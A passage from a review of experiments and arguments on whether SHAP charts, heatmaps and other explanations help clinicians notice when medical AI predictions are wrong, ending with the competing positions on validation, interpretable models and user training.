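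The study randomized which participants saw heatmaps, so it can separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. Its main weakness is that participants read descriptions instead of examining patients. It also tested only one common type of heatmap, so the result may not apply to LRP and is even less likely to apply to a SHAP chart of laboratory values.

### Where doctors look when the advice is dangerous

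Nagendran and colleagues put 19 intensive care doctors in a simulation suite with a mannequin, a monitor and a patient's chart. Each doctor prescribed the next hour's doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed an AI recommendation, which was either safe or dangerously wrong, and the doctor could change the prescription. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where the doctors looked.

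The screen showed four explanations at once: the importance of each feature, similar cases from the training data, a mortality estimate, and a comparison of the expected value of different treatments. Of these, the feature importance display is most like a SHAP chart. The researchers invented the recommendations instead of generating them with a working model.

Doctors fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Nearly all the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. They fixated on the explanations an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance. The doctors seem to have noticed that something was wrong without turning to the explanations to find out what. They still rated the explanations as useful, at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but their rating of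 each type was unrelated to how often they looked at it.

This experiment is weaker evidence against explanations than it first appears. Each patient's explanations were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so even a doctor who studied them closely would have found no warning. Every doctor saw explanations, so there was no comparison group that saw only predictions. Nagendran and colleagues also acknowledge that 19 doctors were too few to detect a modest difference in attention.

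The doctors' final doses of the blood pressure drug were on average 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute away from the unsafe recommendations and 0.04 away from the safe ones, so they did not simply copy dangerous advice. However, the researchers had deliberately made the unsafe advice extreme, and a subtler error might have been harder to resist.

### Estimating the age of a fetus

In an experiment by Nicolson and colleagues, nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images in three stages of 65 images each. They worked alone in the first stage, saw the model's estimate in the second, and saw both the estimate and an explanation in the third. The model compares parts of an image with parts of its training images, and the explanation showed these matches with heatmaps.

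The participants' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimate, and to 14.3 when they also saw the explanation. The second improvement could easily be due to chance (p = 0.6). The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so the participants would have done better to copy it every time. In the last stage, they under-relied on the model about twice as often as they over-relied on it, so a safeguard that only made them more sceptical would have increased their errors.

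Individual results also differed widely from the averages. One participant agreed with the model for 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Those who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would. A hospital therefore could not have chosen in advance which staff should see the explanations.

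Explanations made the participants slightly more confident but did not significantly change their trust in the model or their reliance on it. The three stages partly separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. But all participants completed the stages in the same order, so practice could account for some of the improvement.

### A SHAP chart beside a wrong recommendation

Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, tested SHAP with CORONET, a tool that helps decide whether patients with cancer and COVID-19 need to be in hospital. Twenty-three health professionals decided whether to admit ten invented patients. They saw the tool's recommendation and a severity score from 0 to 3 for every patient, and for the last five they also saw a SHAP bar chart and a plot comparing the patient with past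 patients.

Each set contained one patient whom the tool wrongly recommended sending home. Both patients needed admission because of complications or risks linked to recent chemotherapy, which the tool does not take into account. Of the 23 professionals, 15 followed the wrong recommendation without the explanation and 11 followed it with the explanation.

Wysocki and colleagues list reduced over-reliance as a benefit of explanations. Their design does not support this well, because the two wrong recommendations concerned different patients and everyone saw them in the same order. The difference of four people out of 23 could also be due to chance.

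Almost half of the professionals still made the dangerous decision, which is the more telling result. The SHAP chart could not have shown them the problem, because it has no bar for information that the model lacks. The chart could be faithful to the model and medically sensible while the recommendation was wrong. This is a counterexample to the idea that bad predictions come with bad explanations. Such cases are probably common, because a doctor at the bedside almost always has some information that the software lacks.

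The professionals also agreed with the tool faster when they saw explanations, taking a median of 38 seconds instead of 48. Wysocki and colleagues suspect over-reliance, but they accept that practice or fading interest could have the same effect. The professionals took longer to disagree with the tool when they saw explanations, 84 seconds instead of 61, but this difference was not statistically significant.

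In Bergomi and colleagues' study, half of the predictions were wrong, but clinicians agreed with 86% of all predictions. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they also accepted 72% of the wrong ones. The explanations did not prevent this, but the study cannot show whether they caused it, because the clinicians never saw predictions without explanations.

### A warning of low oxygen during surgery

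The best-known early use of SHAP in hospital medicine is Prescience, a system that predicts hypoxaemia, or low blood oxygen, during general anaesthesia. Lundberg, Nair and colleagues trained it on minute-by-minute records from more than 50,000 operations (*Explainable machine-learning predictions for the prevention of hypoxaemia during surgery*, 2018). Prescience shows the current risk and the factors that raise or lower it. According to the University of Washington, where the team worked, anaesthesiologists had told the developers that a prediction alone was not enough.

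Anaesthesiologists anticipated hypoxaemia better with the system than without it. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that doctors who now anticipate 15% of these events could anticipate 30% with the system. It gave doctors both a risk figure and an explanation, so the risk figure alone might account for all of the improvement. The explanations were broadly consistent with what anaesthesiologists already knew, but this is only weak evidence that the explanations added anything.

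The system was also not yet in clinical use in 2018, when the University of Washington's *Prescience interpretable machine learning system for predicting complications during surgery* mentioned plans to refine it and its interface before anyone used it in operating rooms. Eight years later, *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* still lists the lack of evidence from prospective trials among the critical gaps, although SHAP has become the dominant explanation method in the field.

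### When an explanation persuades

Explanations can make clinicians follow advice they would otherwise ignore. Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, asked 28 healthcare workers, mostly nurses, to estimate two patients' chances of a heart attack before and after seeing a model's prediction. One prediction came with an explanation and the other without, in random order. The explanation, from a method called Doctor XAI, marked the past diagnoses that had influenced the prediction and some missing ones that would have changed it.

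The median weight of advice was 0 without the explanation and 0.31 with it. So at least half of the participants ignored the unexplained advice, while a typical participant who started at 40% would have moved to about 59% after an explained prediction. Questionnaires alone would have missed this effect, because participants' stated trust in the two versions did not differ significantly and most were dissatisfied with the explanation that had influenced them.

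The extra reliance was justified here because Panigutti and colleagues used only patients for whom the model was right. Equally persuasive explanations could do harm when the model is wrong. Nicolson and colleagues cite an experiment on choosing antidepressants in which explanations of incorrect predictions made clinicians' choices worse. They also cite work by Gaube and colleagues in which explanations could help non-experts read X-rays but did not significantly improve experts' performance. Less experienced staff may therefore benefit most from good explanations, though they are probably also the least able to recognise bad ones.

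### What the wider evidence from imaging adds

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of medical images. Of the 34 that explicitly measured decisions or accuracy, 23 reported a positive effect. This count overstates the benefit of explanations because it includes improvements that came from predictions. One of the 23 studies tested 35 neurosurgeons on brain scans. Working alone, they were right 82.5% of the time. This rose to 87.7% with the model's prediction and 88.5% when a heatmap was added, but the gain from the heatmap was not statistically significant. When a heatmap led a surgeon to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

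The order of the tests can also produce positive results. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read the same 912 images first without Grad-CAM heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% and they read about 25% faster, but familiarity with the images could explain at least part of both gains.

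Only six of the studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed explicitly tested whether explanations protect against the model's mistakes. Two found that they did, two found the opposite, and the other two found no effect or mixed results. In one of the negative studies, 28 clinicians received increasingly detailed explanations of breast cancer predictions and became less accurate than they had been with the simplest ones.

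Both positive studies used designs meant to make clinicians think before agreeing. One showed arguments for and against a diagnosis. The other showed similar past cases instead of a heatmap, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. The studies had only 10 and 16 clinicians, so the approach is promising at best. It is plausible, though, because comparing two possible diagnoses requires clinicians to make a decision, unlike glancing at a heatmap.

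The review also describes a larger experiment that it excluded because people had drawn the explanations by hand. Ninety-two radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numbers reduced their over-reliance on wrong suggestions. An unfaithful attribution method can't account for this result, since the explanations were hand-drawn, so better attribution algorithms alone may not reduce over-reliance.

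Explanations may have no effect outside the laboratory. In one of the few studies with real patients, 45 emergency doctors received predictions and Grad-CAM heatmaps for chest X-rays during their normal work and did not change their diagnoses. However, a study at three other centres reported better diagnoses, so the setting may matter.

Nine of the reviewed studies used SHAP and two used LRP. In the more rigorous LRP study, 118 participants were randomly assigned to see LRP heatmaps, LIME heatmaps or counterfactual images. The counterfactual images did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the participants were not experts, and none of these measures shows whether medical decisions improved.

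Ud Din and colleagues' search ended in November 2025 and covered only images, not tables of laboratory values. They describe randomised controlled trials as absent from the field, but they missed important work by Jabbour and colleagues, who had randomised almost four times as many clinicians as took part in the largest study in their review.

The main experiments differ in how well they isolate the contribution of the explanation:

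| Experiment | Participants | Explanation | Does the design separate it from the prediction? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 hospital clinicians | Heatmap on a chest X-ray | Yes, by random assignment |
| Panigutti and colleagues | 28 healthcare workers | Diagnoses that mattered to the model | Yes, in random order, but only for correct advice |
| Nicolson and colleagues | 10 ultrasound staff | Matching image parts with heatmaps | Partly, because the order was fixed |
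| Wysocki and colleagues | 23 health professionals | SHAP bar chart and comparison plot | Partly, because patients differed and the order was fixed |
| Nagendran and colleagues | 19 intensive care doctors | Four types at once, including feature importance | No, everyone saw explanations |
| Lundberg and colleagues, surgery | Anaesthesiologists | SHAP-based risk factors | No, risk and explanation came together |

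### Validate the model instead

Ghassemi and colleagues (2021) argue that a doctor with one patient often has no way to check whether an explanation of the model's decision is sensible, and so falls back on unsupported intuition. They accept that explanations can be useful for studying a model's behaviour over many cases. For individual decisions, they prefer rigorous validation, meaning tests of the model's performance on new patients from the hospital that developed it and from elsewhere.

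Jabbour and colleagues' trial casts doubt on whether explanations of image models improve clinical decisions, because heatmaps that pointed at irrelevant features did not reliably stop a biased model from misleading clinicians. Low comprehension scores, such as those of medical students who read SHAP charts for cancer risk, add to this doubt.

Clinical trials can also show that a system works without establishing how well its users understand its reasoning. *Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology* describes a randomised trial by Wijnberge and colleagues of software that warns of low blood pressure during surgery. Patients in the warning group had low blood pressure for a median of 8.0 minutes, compared with 32.7 minutes under standard care. Unlike the explanation experiments above, this trial measured an effect on patients, though less time with low blood pressure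 does not by itself show fewer complications or deaths.

A faulty model will pass validation if the test data contain the same shortcut as the training data, as happened with the breast tissue images whose labels described only the central cell. Testing at other hospitals reduces this risk only if their data lack the shortcut.

### Use a model that people can read

Rudin (2019) rejects a different assumption in the argument, that a post hoc explanation reports what the model did. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she argues that such an explanation must be wrong in some cases, since one that always matched the model would be equivalent to it. If so, a bad explanation may result from a flaw in the explanation method rather than in the model, and a bad prediction may come with a convincing explanation. She proposes using interpretable models,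 such as short scoring systems, instead. She also disputes that these models are usually less accurate when the features are meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure.

The faithfulness tests described earlier support her distrust of heatmaps, particularly those from LRP rules that largely ignore a network's last layers. Her objection applies less well to exact SHAP values, which can be correct about the model but explain less than the doctor wants to know.

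Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, cite an interpretable stroke model by Letham and colleagues that matched the most accurate machine-learning methods and was as easy to read as conventional scoring systems. It is harder to see how an interpretable model could replace a network that analyses whole slides or scans.

An interpretable model also removes only the doubt about whether the explanation is faithful to the model. If CORONET were a simple scoring system, it would still leave out recent chemotherapy, and a busy doctor could still act on its score. None of the experiments above tested whether clinicians catch more mistakes with an interpretable model than with a complex model and a SHAP chart.

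### Keep the explanations and train the users

Cinà and colleagues defend the clinical use of explanations while accepting many of the criticisms. They agree that explanations can be wrong and that users tend to believe those that confirm what they already think, but deny that these problems are reasons to abandon explanations. They point out that researchers often misuse p-values, and that the remedy is to train researchers better rather than to abandon significance tests.

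They disagree with Ghassemi and colleagues, arguing that the problem of judging a single case mostly concerns images. A heatmap over a kidney does not show what the model detected there, whereas a glucose value has a clear meaning. If a chart shows that the model treated a worrying laboratory result as harmless, a clinician has a specific reason to distrust the prediction.

The distinction is reasonable, but there is little evidence of its practical benefit. The closest test is the CORONET experiment, in which almost half of the professionals followed a wrong recommendation when shown a SHAP chart. The recommendation was wrong because information was missing, so the experiment did not test the case Cinà and colleagues describe, in which the model gives the wrong weight to a value shown in the chart.

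They also see no need to choose between explanation and validation. They think thorough validation should be the default, but trials are slow and expensive, and an explanation can expose an implausible model before a trial starts. Developers have used attributions to find shortcuts in models, which supports this claim. This is a reason to give explanations to developers, who can look at thousands of cases and retrain the model, but it does not show that a clinician with one patient will benefit.

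For clinical use, Cinà and colleagues rely more on oversight. They argue that clinicians who see the reasons for a model's output can notice and report unforeseen failures, which validation before deployment cannot do. None of the experiments above measured whether clinicians reported a suspicious model, and the losses in accuracy in Jabbour and colleagues' trial suggest that many would not have noticed one.

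In practice, the three positions overlap considerably. Cinà and colleagues also recommend a simple, readable model wherever one is possible, and nobody in the dispute opposes validation. The remaining disagreement is about whether to show clinicians an attribution when the model is too complex to read. Nagendran and colleagues outline an experiment that could help settle it, with six groups, each given safe or unsafe advice with a good explanation, a poor one or none. Until someone has run such a test on a particular tool with its intended users, a hospital has no good reason to count a SHAP chart or heatmap as protection against the tool's mistakes.
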